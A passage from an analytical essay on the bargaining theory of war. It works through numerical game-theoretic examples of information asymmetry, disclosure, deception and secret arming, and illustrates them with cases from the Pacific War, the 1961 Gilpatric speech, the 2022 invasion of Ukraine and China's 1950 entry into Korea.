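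A state with the defence expects to win 57% of the time on average, which makes war look slightly better than peace. Two such states are therefore mutually optimistic, but they do not fight. Each knows that an opponent with the weapon would attack, so if no attack comes, it can infer that the opponent lacks the weapon and that the odds in a war would be even. Only states with the weapon start wars, and war occurs in five of the nine possible pairings.

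Now suppose the leader can see the rival's position, and the rival knows this. A leader with the weapon no longer attacks a rival that has the defence, so the rival can no longer infer from the leader's restraint that the leader lacks the weapon. The rival's estimate returns to 57%, and it attacks. War now occurs in seven of the nine pairings. In the two new wars, the leader knows the fight will be even, while the rival hopes the leader has a weapon it can beat.

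The leader cannot prevent these wars because the peaceful terms are fixed. A leader that can change the terms can offer an optimistic rival more.

### When the rival's optimism closes the bargaining range

Suppose the leader forecasts perfectly and knows its chance of winning is 0.6. The costs of war are again 0.10 for the leader and 0.15 for the rival. The leader also knows what the rival believes, and demands the most the rival will accept, as long as that settlement is better for the leader than war.

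| Rival's estimate of the leader's chance | Largest demand it accepts | Result | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's true expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (correct) | 0.75 | Peace | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | Peace | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | Peace | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | War | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the rival refuses any demand above 0.45, while the leader prefers war to anything below 0.50. No settlement is acceptable to both, so they fight, even though the leader knows everything, including that the rival is mistaken.

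In general, if the rival puts the leader's chance at r instead of the true p, it accepts demands up to r + cB. The leader will not take less than p − cA. The bargaining range is empty when

p − cA > r + cB, or p − r > cA + cB.

War therefore follows when the rival's error is larger than the combined costs of war. Here the error is 0.30 and the costs add up to 0.25. If better targeting cut the leader's own cost from 0.10 to 0.02, an error of more than 0.17 would be enough. (The leader's forecast has to be right for this to hold. If the leader were overoptimistic too, its error would be added to the rival's.)

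The leader expects 0.50 from war and the rival expects 0.55, which adds up to more than the whole prize, so the bargaining range is empty. An empty range counts as mutual optimism under Fey and Ramsay's definition for bargaining models, even though only the rival is wrong here.

Optimism benefits the rival as long as a bargaining range remains. A rival that wrongly puts the leader's chance of winning at 0.40 keeps 0.45 instead of the 0.25 it would get if it knew the truth, because the leader prefers conceding the larger share to fighting. If the rival's error is just over 0.25, however, the range closes and the two sides fight, so the rival's expected payoff falls from about 0.50 to 0.25. The leader can foresee this, but it cannot get more than 0.50 unless it changes the rival's mind.

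### Whether the rival should learn from a firm demand

The leader's refusal to take 0.45 should make the rival doubt its own estimate, just as Bob's willingness to play makes Alice doubt her 4. A leader with only a 30% chance of winning would expect 0.20 from war and would therefore accept 0.45.

Slantchev and Tarar explain why the comparison with such games fails. A player with a low roll gains nothing by agreeing to play, but a weak state in a crisis can gain by acting willing to fight, because the other side may make concessions to avoid a war. A leader who stands firm could therefore be strong or bluffing.

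The rival can still learn more if its estimate of 0.3 is an average over two possibilities. In this example, it thinks there is a 25% chance that the leader is strong and would win with probability 0.6, and a 75% chance that the leader is weak and would win with probability 0.2. Only the leader knows which is true. The rival would accept a demand of up to 0.35 if it knew the leader was weak, and up to 0.75 if it knew the leader was strong.

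Weak leaders would also demand 0.75 if the rival always believed that demand, but a strong leader would always have to fight if the rival never believed it. In one equilibrium (a pattern of choices in which neither side can gain by changing its own), strong leaders demand 0.75 and weak ones demand 0.35. The rival always accepts the smaller demand but accepts the larger one only 38% of the time. A weak leader that bluffed would get 0.75 with probability 0.38 and otherwise fight a war worth 0.10 to it. That averages 0.35, which is what it gets without bluffing.

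The rival now learns the truth from the demand and still fights a strong leader 62% of the time. It gets 0.25 whether it accepts or refuses, and the risk of refusal deters weak leaders from making the demand a strong leader would make. The overall chance of war is 15%. It would be 25% if the rival learned nothing from the demand, because it would then refuse every strong leader.

Under Fey and Ramsay's condition for guaranteed peace, no other pattern of demands would eliminate the risk of war, because the gap between the average chance of winning and the strong leader's chance is 0.30, and the costs of war total only 0.25.

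If the leader were as ignorant as the rival, there would be no war. Both would put the leader's chance of winning at 0.3, the leader would demand 0.45, and the rival would accept. Knowing its true chance reduces the leader's expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.41, while the rival gets 0.55 on average in both cases. The leader bears the whole loss from war because the rival knows the leader is informed and has to guard against a bluff.

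Learning the rival's cost of war lets the leader fit its demand to the rival it faces, which lowers the risk of war. Learning its own chance of winning has the opposite effect, because the rival cannot share that knowledge and has reason to doubt what the leader claims. An AI system that forecasts the course of a war could provide both kinds of knowledge, so its effect on the risk of war would depend on which mattered more in the dispute.

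The outcome may also depend on how easily the rival could check the leader's claim. *Bargaining and Information Acquisition* (Chatterjee, Dong and Hoshino, 2025) studies a seller who knows whether an object is valuable and makes a single offer to a buyer who doesn't. After hearing the offer, the buyer can pay for a test that either confirms the high value or reveals nothing. In the equilibrium the paper selects, as the cost of the test approaches zero, the buyer gets the entire surplus without ever using the test.

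If this carried over to crises, a rival with cheap access to satellite images or good forecasting models could get better terms without using either. The result cannot carry over completely, because the object is worth nothing to the seller if it goes unsold, whereas a strong leader can always fight and, in the example, would never settle for less than 0.50.

It may also help if the rival can see that the leader has gathered information. *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency* found in a laboratory experiment that people accepted offers more often when they could observe whether the other side had acquired information. A leader might do better still by proving what it knows, but proof can reveal its sources.

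### Two paths to victory in the Pacific War

In the dice game, the only thing to learn is the other player's number. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) shows that rational states can remain mutually optimistic when each is unsure of both the other's capabilities and its resolve. If a weak state refuses a harsh offer, the strong state cannot tell whether its opponent has a better army than expected or is simply willing to suffer more. The weak state also learns little from the offer, because in Debs's equilibrium the strong state makes the same harsh offer whatever its own strength and resolve.

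In this model, a first round of fighting may decide the war or end in stalemate, after which the strong state makes a new offer. The strong state doubts the weak state's capabilities and hopes its opponent will collapse in the first round. The weak state doubts the strong state's resolve and hopes that, after a stalemate, its opponent will tire of the war and offer better terms.

The weak state's hope depends on the possibility of stalemate. In the ultimatum game, the rival's limit is p + cB, which does not depend on the leader's resolve. But suppose, in a simplified version with a single prize, that the first round decides the war half the time and otherwise ends in stalemate, and that the rival wins one in five of the decisive rounds. After a stalemate, a resolute leader would offer the rival 0.20 and an irresolute one 0.60. If fighting costs the rival 0.15, war is worth 0.05 to it when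 it is sure the leader is resolute, but 0.20 when it is 75% sure the leader is irresolute. In the second case it will refuse some terms it would accept in the first, even if it has estimated both sides' forces correctly.

Debs applies this to the Pacific War. In 1940 the American economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's, and American military capabilities were about four times as great. Japanese officials took this into account, and before the Imperial Conference of 6 September 1941 they judged it nearly impossible to make the United States surrender. They thought the war might instead end through "a great change in American public opinion", perhaps after Japanese successes in the south or a British surrender.

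The evidence for the American side of the argument is weaker. Debs relies mainly on Roosevelt's wartime statements, such as his January 1943 call for Japan's unconditional surrender. These statements show that Roosevelt wanted to destroy Japan's power to make war, but not that he expected a quick collapse in 1941. Other scholars explain Japan's decision by its fear of long-term decline under American economic pressure, which would have given it a reason to fight even if it saw American resolve realistically.

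The United States had an information edge in 1941 because its codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams while the two governments negotiated in Washington over Japan's expansion in Asia and the American oil embargo. The codebreakers learned a good deal about Japan's negotiating position, though not about the navy's plan to attack Pearl Harbor. But Japan's hopes rested on a belief about how long Americans would be willing to fight, and reading Japanese telegrams could not correct that belief. In 1921 a similar edge had helped Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes hold out for his proposed ratio of naval strength, when the alternative was a shipbuilding race that Japan was poorly placed to win. In 1941 the alternative to a deal was war, and Japanese leaders thought they had a way to make it bearable.

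The summer of 1945 is closer to the case in which the better-informed side can see its rival's mistake. On 21 July, the Japanese foreign minister, Tōgō Shigenori, telegraphed his ambassador in Moscow that Japan could not accept unconditional surrender under any circumstances. American officials, who were decoding this traffic, concluded on 27 July that Japan was holding out mainly because its army leaders failed to see that their defences were "utterly inadequate."

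The day before, the Allies had set out their terms in the Potsdam Declaration and threatened Japan with destruction, but this did not correct this belief. Prime Minister Suzuki Kantarō took the Allies' discussion of terms as a sign that their resolve was weakening and they wanted to end the war. He told a group of businessmen that "if we hold firm, they will yield before we do."

Debs argues that the atomic bombs and the Soviet declaration of war ended this hope by showing that Japan could not count on fighting a costly invasion. Historians still disagree about which of the two mattered more. Even after Nagasaki, the leadership split three to three until the emperor intervened. Washington also changed its terms slightly by agreeing that the emperor could stay under Allied authority, so Japan's loss of optimism was not the only thing that made a settlement possible.

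## Uncertainty about how much the other side knows

In July 1945 American officials were reading the Japanese foreign minister's telegrams without his knowledge. A state in Japan's position has to guess how strong and determined its opponent is, and also what its opponent has found out. Uncertainty about what the other side knows or believes, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts, is called higher-order uncertainty.

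Suppose the rival's army is short of fuel, so it has the high cost of war, 0.25. The leader has learned this from a source in the fuel ministry and demands 0.85. The rival knows about the shortage but not whether the leader does. If the demand is a true ultimatum, this uncertainty doesn't matter, because the rival gets 0.15 whether it accepts or fights. But if the leader can make another offer, the rival has a reason to refuse at first. A leader that didn't know about the shortage might be bluffing and might soon settle for 0.65, which would leave the rival 0.20 better off.

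### Why doubt about the leader's knowledge delays a settlement

*Uncertainty About Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining* (Feinberg and Skrzypacz, 2005) studies a seller who makes repeated offers to a buyer. The buyer puts either a high or a low value on the object. The seller may know that the value is high or may be uninformed, and a high-value buyer can't tell which. Both know that the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so a deal is always possible, and the only harm from disagreement is delay.

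The leader is again a seller of peace, for which a high-cost rival will pay up to 0.35 and a low-cost one up to 0.15. Delay becomes continued conflict, in which both sides get only what war is worth to them until they settle. Imagine twelve such disputes:

| Number of disputes | Rival's cost of war | Does the leader know it? | Surplus from settling at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | High | Yes | 0.35 |
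| 3 | High | No | 0.35 |
| 7 | Low | No | 0.15 |

An uninformed leader is in one of the last ten disputes, so it puts the chance of a high-cost rival at 30%. A high-cost rival is in one of the first five, so it puts the chance that the leader doesn't know its cost at 60%. If the rival could see what the leader knew, all twelve disputes would end immediately. An informed leader would demand 0.85, an uninformed leader would demand the safe 0.65, and the rival would accept in both cases.

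Feinberg and Skrzypacz prove that this cannot happen when the rival is in doubt. Their proof assumes that every dispute ends almost at once and then adds up what each side could secure for itself:

- An informed leader could get nearly 0.35 more than war is worth to it. It would only have to hold out slightly longer than an uninformed leader would find worthwhile, and the rival would then know that it was informed. Over two disputes this comes to 0.70.
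- An uninformed leader could copy the informed one for a short time, collect 0.35 from each high-cost rival and then settle with the low-cost ones for 0.15. Over ten disputes this comes to 2.10.
- A high-cost rival could hold out for a short time, as a low-cost one would, and wait for an uninformed leader to settle for 0.65. This would save it 0.20 in three disputes, or 0.60 altogether.

These sums add up to 3.40, but the total surplus across the twelve disputes is only 2.80. The three cannot all get what they could secure, so the assumption must be wrong, and some of the disputes have to drag on. This is true however quickly the leader can make new offers.

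Feinberg and Skrzypacz also construct an equilibrium with this delay. With the numbers above and very frequent offers, an informed leader starts by demanding 0.75 and gradually raises this to 0.85 as the rival becomes more confident that the leader is informed. An uninformed leader settles for 0.65 immediately 13% of the time. Otherwise it copies the informed leader's demands and gives up at a random later time. A low-cost rival refuses everything above 0.65, and a high-cost one holds out for a random length of time.

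The longest of these standoffs destroys 29% of the surplus, which takes a little over three years if each year of conflict destroys a tenth of what remains. On average, delay destroys about 9% of the surplus. The informed leader's expected payoff is 0.75, compared with 0.85 if the rival knew the leader was informed. A high-cost rival benefits from this uncertainty because it expects about 0.26 instead of the 0.15 it would get if it knew the leader was informed.

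The proof covers only equilibria that meet two conditions. First, the rival must not attribute an unusual move to an uninformed leader if only an informed one could gain from it. Second, once the rival knows which kind of leader it faces, the two must bargain as if the rival had known from the beginning. Without such conditions, the rival could treat any unexpectedly high demand as a sign of ignorance, and even an informed leader would have to settle early for little.

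A more serious limitation is that the delay depends on the informed leader being completely certain of the rival's cost. Feinberg and Skrzypacz show that the delay disappears if the leader is only, say, 99% sure that the cost is high. A certain leader can wait because it learns nothing from a refusal, but a leader that is 99% sure takes each refusal as a hint that it was wrong and lowers its demand. The high-cost rival expects this and holds out, and the demand quickly falls towards 0.65. A nearly certain leader therefore does almost no better than an ignorant one, much like the buyer in Daley and Green's model who cannot hold to a low price.

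The delay result might apply to real disputes even though it assumes complete certainty, which no intelligence service ever has. The leader in the model can make a new offer at any moment, but governments may need weeks to agree on each one. The more confident a leader is, the more refusals it takes to wear that leader down. A leader who is 99.9% sure might therefore hold out long enough for the rival to treat the leader as certain.

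Applying the trade model to war has other limits too. Delay in the model only uses up time, whereas fighting can destroy one side's army, change the balance of power and show both sides how strong they are. The model therefore fits a blockade, a sanctions campaign or a long border standoff better than a full-scale war. In the model, only the rival's resolve is hidden and the leader makes every offer. A rival that could propose its own terms might end the standoff sooner.

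### A rival that can learn its own strength in secret

The leader may be equally unsure what the rival knows, including what the rival knows about itself. Gibilisco and colleagues show that a leader that takes the entire surplus gives the rival the strongest reason to learn its own strength.

Suppose the leader's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and the costs of war are 0.10 for the leader and 0.15 for the rival. War is then worth between 0.05 and 0.45 to the rival, or 0.25 on average. If the leader thinks the rival knows no more than this, it demands 0.75 and leaves the rival 0.25.

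This offer leaves the rival indifferent between accepting and fighting, so almost any news about its own strength would help it choose. Half the time, a secret exercise would show that it was stronger than average and should fight. Fighting in those cases would gain it 0.10 on average, so the exercise is worth 0.05 to it. If the leader offered 0.35 instead, only very good news would change the rival's mind, and the exercise would be worth just 0.0125. The exercise would also be worth 0.0125 if the leader offered 0.15, because the rival would refuse unless it learned that it was very weak.

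The risk of war depends on what the exercise costs:

| Cost of the exercise to the rival | Chance that the rival learns its strength | Leader's demand | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.028 | 100% | 0.70 | 38% |
| 0.04 | 93% | 0.73 | 42% |
| Just below 0.05 | 89% | 0.75 | 44% |
| Above 0.05 | 0% | 0.75 | 0% |

When the exercise is cheap, the leader knows that the rival will hold it and makes a somewhat better offer. At a moderate cost, a rival that expected this better offer would skip the exercise. The leader would then go back to demanding 0.75, which would make the exercise worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, the rival holds the exercise some of the time and the leader cannot tell whether it has. As the exercise becomes more expensive, the rival learns its strength slightly less often, but the leader's offer also gets worse. The worse offer has the larger effect, so the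 risk of war rises.

If the rival's strength is much more uncertain than this, or war is much less destructive, the leader offers an informed rival less than an ignorant one, because an offer that satisfied even the strongest types would concede too much. This is when an ignorant rival may refuse an offer meant for an informed one.

Better intelligence might show the leader that the exercise took place but not how it went. In the example, the rival would then hold the exercise whenever it cost less than about 0.078, because the leader would make a better offer after seeing it. The risk of war would be 38% at any cost below that threshold. This is an improvement on the case where the leader cannot see the exercise if it costs 0.04. If it costs 0.06, however, the rival would not hold an exercise that the leader could not see, and there would be no war. Gibilisco and colleagues suggest that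 a rival might publicise an exercise and censor the results, which in this example would get it the better offer.

### The disclosure dilemma

A leader can remove the rival's doubts by showing what it knows, but the rival may then find the source or repair the weakness.

In the fuel example, an informed leader that keeps its source hidden expects 0.75 after the standoff. If it shows its proof, it can demand 0.85 immediately. But if the rival finds more fuel before settling, the rival's cost of war falls to 0.05 and the leader gets only 0.65. Disclosure is therefore better for the leader when the rival has less than a 50% chance of finding more fuel before settling. The threshold is lower if the leader expects later disputes, because exposing the source means losing it for those too.

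A state could try to avoid this by stating what it knows without proving it, but an adversary is unlikely to believe such a claim, as Green and Long (2017) point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. They suggest that, before revealing a secret capability, a state ask whether it has another way to do the same job and how easily the adversary could counter the capability. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, they find that states are more likely to signal a capability if they could duplicate it and the adversary might struggle to counter it.

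In 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepts of their radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. It could risk this because the United States had other ways of listening and the Soviet air defence forces were slow to change. But in the 1960s, Washington kept secret how well it could track Soviet missile submarines, fearing that Moscow would make them quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, Moscow responded, and the United States needed years to regain part of its lost advantage.

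Codebreaking does badly on both questions, since a government can change its ciphers quickly and the side reading its messages may have no substitute for them. Hughes could use Japan's decoded telegrams at the Washington conference to decide how long to wait, but he could hardly have revealed them to Admiral Katō to convince him that waiting was pointless.

A government can sometimes reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting Moscow see that the technology was real while apparently feeding it false technical details. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also considers partial disclosure possible, and adds that a weapon kept completely secret may work badly because nobody has practised with it under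 realistic conditions.

A rival can also learn a good deal from a government's public statements. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that American statements in those years would have led any reasonable analyst to infer that the navy intended to hunt Soviet missile submarines. But Moscow could not tell from that intention how many submarines the navy could find.

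### Secret access to nuclear command systems

In the fuel example the rival knows its own weakness, but the dilemma is more dangerous when the rival does not. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) consider a state that has secretly broken into the networks its opponent uses to detect an attack and order missile launches.

Nuclear weapons usually make it easy for states to agree about the balance of power. A government can parade its missiles and let satellites photograph them, because an enemy that knows about them still cannot stop them all. But an attacker that described its access to a computer network in enough detail to be believed would also be telling the victim what to fix. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, took years to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

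In a nuclear crisis, an attacker with secret access to its opponent's nuclear systems stands firm because it knows that the opponent's missiles may not launch, while the opponent stands firm because it thinks they will. The access raises the attacker's chance of winning and lowers its expected cost of war, but the opponent's estimates do not change. Both changes help to close the bargaining range.

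Gartzke and Lindsay analyze how the danger changes if the victim finds the intrusion. If it can't repair the damage in time, it may back down or launch its missiles before it loses them. If it repairs the damage, the two sides agree about the balance of power again, but the victim has learned that its opponent was preparing to disarm it, which may make the crisis worse. A state that wrongly believes its networks are compromised may also give in to a bluff or feel the same pressure to launch first.

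Some researchers think the most dangerous pairing is a strong state with a much weaker one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is better able to break into the other's systems, and the weak one is less likely to notice. Breaking in makes war more likely, but it is tempting because it could save many lives if war came anyway.

This argument rests on incentives rather than cases because the relevant operations are secret. It also assumes that the attacker can break in. Lindsay (2019) stresses how hard it is to get into such networks and control them unnoticed. An attacker unsure whether its access would work when needed would have less reason to stand firm.

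### The Gilpatric speech of 1961

The best-documented attempt to tell a rival that its secret had been discovered came during the Berlin crisis. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted for years about his long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the claim that the United States was behind in missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs and other intelligence had shown that the Soviet force was small. The U.S. *National Intelligence Estimate* attributed this to a decision to build only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one, which would probably not be ready until late 1962.

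Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had, but he could not be sure that Kennedy did. As long as Kennedy might believe Khrushchev's boasts about his arsenal, threatening Berlin could win concessions.

On 21 October, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, spoke to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. According to the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, it could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* reports that he also said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Washington had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

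The excerpts give figures for American forces but not for Soviet missiles, and do not mention satellites. Moscow could work out what Washington knew without learning exactly how Washington had found out. The answer to Green and Long's second question also favored the speech, because Khrushchev could not build a new missile force in a few weeks.

It is hard to tell whether the speech worked. Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline for a Berlin settlement four days before it, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other in the city a week after it. In a 1986 interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said the speech was meant to convince Moscow that Washington would meet any threat over Berlin. He said it was also meant to win over NATO allies, whom Washington wanted to build up their conventional forces. Asked about its effect, he said only that it had made his talks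 with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

The speech could show what Washington knew about missiles but could not prove that Kennedy would risk a war. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that at the end of 1961 Khrushchev was still telling Soviet officials that Kennedy would do anything to prevent nuclear war.

Khrushchev also found a faster way to change the balance than building long-range missiles. The Soviet Union already had many medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba. JFK: The Last Speech, a website on Kennedy's presidency, describes the Cuban deployment as part of a high-risk policy that Khrushchev announced to the Soviet leadership in January 1962, three months after Gilpatric's speech. Khrushchev had wanted to change the balance before the speech, so it cannot have been the only cause. But once his bluff had failed, he had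 more reason to want real missiles within range.

### The disclosures before the invasion of Ukraine

In early November 2021, President Joe Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow to warn Vladimir Putin that the United States had seen his preparations to invade Ukraine. In December American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. In January they said publicly that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own proxies as a pretext, and Britain named a Ukrainian politician it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government. In early February American officials described a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity. Russia invaded on 24 February.

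American officials were again trying to reveal their conclusions and hide their sources. When a reporter asked for evidence of the planned film, the State Department's spokesman would not provide any. The French and German governments doubted for months that Putin would invade, partly because they remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Gilpatric's speech had largely avoided this credibility problem because its main audience, Khrushchev, already knew that what it implied about his missiles was true.

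Putin also knew that the warnings were accurate, so he could have had little doubt that Washington had good information about his plans. That gave him only a weak reason to change them. He could invade even if Washington knew what he intended, whereas Khrushchev's threats depended on Kennedy believing his boasts. Biden had already said that he would not send American troops to fight in Ukraine. The disclosures may have spoiled some of Russia's pretexts and helped the allies agree on sanctions quickly, but neither effect made an invasion look hopeless.

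Putin might have hesitated if he had known how well Ukraine would fight, but Washington could not tell him, because its own agencies had misjudged that too.

### AI capabilities that outsiders cannot measure

An information edge built on AI would probably make a rival less certain of what the other side knows. Khrushchev could guess what a satellite would show of his missile sites. A rival has no comparable way to judge what a secret AI system could infer from intercepted messages, fuel purchases and troop movements, even if it knows that the other side has data on all of them. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, calls AI capabilities "notoriously difficult to measure" and treats this as a reason two sides might disagree about their chances in a war. Goldstein is writing about a conflict between humans and AI systems, but a government assessing another government's AI has the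 same problem and usually less access.

Public test scores help only a little, because the tests use only open information. The leader may also be unwilling to let outsiders test its system, since the rival could learn from the results which of its own activities to hide.

AI could make disclosure safer in one respect. If a leader announces something that only a cabinet minister could have revealed, the rival will start looking for a spy. The announcement gives away less about its source if a good model could have reached the same conclusion from public data. But it is then also weaker proof, because the rival can dismiss it as a model's guess. A high-cost rival that does so has the same reason to hold out as before.

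## Concealment and deception by the weaker side

A rival with a high cost of war gains if the leader knows that cost but cannot prove it, and gains more if the leader never learns it. The rival can hide information, such as by not mentioning a fuel shortage in its messages. It can plant false information, such as orders for fuel it will never receive. It can also arm in secret, so that even a leader who understands its motives cannot tell what it has done.

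### Why a better-read rival has more to hide

In the earlier case where 30% of rivals have the high cost, the leader acts on its source only if the source is right at least 64% of the time. A correct report then leaves a high-cost rival 0.20 worse off. That rival's incentive to conceal therefore grows with the source's accuracy. Shutting the source down is worth 0.13 to the rival at 64% accuracy, 0.16 at 80%, and 0.20 at 100%.

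Hiding alone does not always help. If half of all rivals have the high cost, an uninformed leader demands 0.85 anyway, so a high-cost rival gains nothing by hiding. To do better, it has to convince the leader that its cost is low.

In the example where the rival's cost is spread evenly from 0 to 0.30, rivals with costs above 0.10 keep a share that is 0.10 larger on average when they hide their costs than when the leader can see them. But hiding also brings the risk of war back to one in three.

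### When the leader expects deception

A leader will trust its source less if it knows that its rival might be deceiving it. Suppose half of all rivals have a high cost of war, and the source is always right unless a high-cost rival spends 0.05 to stage signs of a low cost. If no rival staged such signs, the leader would believe every report, and deception would save a high-cost rival 0.20. If every high-cost rival staged them, the reports would be worthless and the leader would demand 0.85 from every rival.

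In equilibrium, three quarters of high-cost rivals deceive. A report of low cost is then false with probability 3/7, the threshold at which the leader is willing to risk demanding 0.85. The leader makes this demand after three quarters of such reports, and low-cost rivals respond by fighting. The risk of war is 37.5%, compared with zero without deception.

Neither side benefits from the deception. High-cost rivals average 0.15, the same as if they were honest, and the leader averages 0.675, the same as if it had no intelligence source. The rivals cannot stop deceiving, because if the leader began to trust its source's reports, high-cost rivals would again gain by deceiving it.

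If only 30% of rivals have the high cost, all of the high-cost rivals deceive and the leader demands 0.65 regardless. A high-cost rival keeps 0.30 after subtracting the cost of deception, and there is no war. Deception therefore brings back war only where an uninformed leader would have risked it.

The risk of war also depends on the cost of deception. If there is a 50% chance that the rival is high-cost, raising the cost of deception from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers the risk of war to 12.5%, and nobody deceives once that cost exceeds 0.20.

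### Arming in secret

States can also create private information where there was none. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that at first know everything about each other, then invest in their forces, and then bargain. In a large class of such models, the states have reason to keep each other uncertain about how much they have armed, even though this creates a risk of war.

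A simplified version, in which only the rival can arm, shows why. The leader's chance of winning is 0.6 if the rival does not arm and 0.4 if it does. Arming costs the rival 0.05, and war costs the leader 0.10 and the rival 0.15. If the leader were sure that the rival had not armed, it would demand 0.75 of the disputed good, and the rival would do better to arm secretly and fight. If the leader were sure that the rival had armed, it would demand only 0.55, and the rival would do better not to arm, since it would get the same offer anyway. So the rival has to be unpredictable. It arms 44% of the time, the leader demands 0.75 a quarter of the time, and war follows in the 11% of cases where both happen.

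If the leader could see the rival's forces, the rival would always arm, the leader would demand 0.55, and there would be no war. On average, each side would get the same as under secrecy (0.55 for the leader and 0.40 for the rival), because the rival's extra spending on weapons would equal the war damage avoided. With or without secrecy, the rival gets 0.15 more than it would if it could not arm. In this example, better intelligence prevents war but more than doubles the chance that the rival arms.

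Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, find a similar trade-off when a big power faces a small one that may be developing advanced weapons. The small power can invite inspectors who never make mistakes. An unarmed country refuses because doubt about its weapons may deter an attack. An armed one may also refuse, because inspectors can verify its weapons but not its intentions, and showing the weapons might convince the big power that it faces the kind of regime that would share them with terrorists. Their examples include Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons and Saddam Hussein's refusal to dispel doubts about Iraq's.

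The big power's leader may be a dove, who attacks only in extreme circumstances if at all; a hawk, who attacks whether or not the small power has weapons; or an opportunist, who wants to attack only if the small power is unarmed. If weapons are visible, the small power always tries to get them, because an opportunist would attack it without them. If they are not visible, uncertainty about whether the small power has them provides some of the same deterrence, and it may try to get them less often.

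For example, suppose half the possible leaders are doves and half are opportunists whose gains from attacking are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. Attacking an armed country brings a loss of 0.5, and leaving it armed brings a loss of 0.1. Half of weapons programmes succeed. When the weapons are secret, a programme is worthwhile only if the chance of attack is at least 35%.

| | Weapons visible | Weapons hidden |
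|---|---|---|
| Small power tries to arm | 100% | 60% |
| Small power has weapons | 50% | 30% |
| Big power attacks | 25% | 35% |

Here ambiguity reduces arming but makes an attack more likely, though it could make an attack less likely with a different distribution of opportunists. The doves gain because the small power arms less. Some opportunists lose because they mistakenly attack an armed country or spare an unarmed one. Baliga and Sjöström show that every type of big-power leader prefers ambiguity if weapons are expensive enough, but not so expensive that the small power would never seek them. The small power may gain or lose, depending on how often mistaken attacks occur.

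How well ambiguity works also depends on the accuracy of the other side's intelligence. In Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser's *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder*, a state with less accurate intelligence is more eager to attack a country that refuses inspection. But in some cases the state's intelligence correctly reports that the country has no bomb, the country refuses inspection anyway, and the state still attacks.

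A country may also face two enemies with opposite motives, one tempted to attack if the country is weak and the other tempted to strike first if it is growing strong. In the model in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015), whether such a country stays ambiguous about its strength depends on how hawkish its enemies are and how accurate their intelligence is.

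### Feigning weakness

A state usually gets better terms by looking strong, but if bargaining fails, it can benefit in the war from having looked weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) models a state that has private information about its strength and makes a demand. Its opponent can reject the demand and, before fighting, decide whether to mobilise more forces. Mobilising is worthwhile only against a strong enemy, so a strong state has a reason to hide its strength in case the talks fail.

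Suppose the rival makes the demand and is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong rival wins 70% of the time against an unprepared leader and 45% against one that has mobilised. For a weak rival, the figures are 30% and 25%. Mobilising costs the leader 0.10, and the costs of war are unchanged.

In the equilibrium with feints, a weak rival demands 0.50. A strong rival demands 0.65 two thirds of the time and otherwise demands 0.50, as a weak rival would. The leader accepts 0.50 but rejects 0.65 in 43% of cases and then mobilises. The table compares this equilibrium with two other cases, one where the leader can see the rival's strength and one where the rival's demand always reveals its strength.

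| | Leader sees the rival's strength | Demand always reveals it | Strong rival sometimes feigns weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rival's payoff | 0.65 | At most 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Weak rival's payoff | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Leader's payoff | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.45 |
| Risk of war | 0% | At least 23% | 14% |

When strong rivals hide their strength, weak rivals gain most, because the leader cannot dismiss a modest demand as a sign of weakness, and the leader loses a little. War is less likely than when strong rivals always reveal their strength, because a strong rival has less need to make the large demand that risks war. If the leader could see the rival's strength, the remaining risk would disappear and strong rivals would be better off too.

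The feint is more dangerous when a strong rival would rather fight an unprepared leader than settle on modest terms, because the rival then makes its modest demand partly hoping that the leader will refuse. Slantchev also finds, surprisingly, that feints become rarer when being caught unprepared would do the leader more damage, because the leader then needs less suspicion to mobilise.

Slantchev's main case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. American forces controlled the air, yet China moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea without being seen. Soldiers who had to march by day were ordered to stand still when aircraft appeared. In late November, the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese soldiers were in the country. General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive to end the war by Christmas, and the Chinese forces defeated it.

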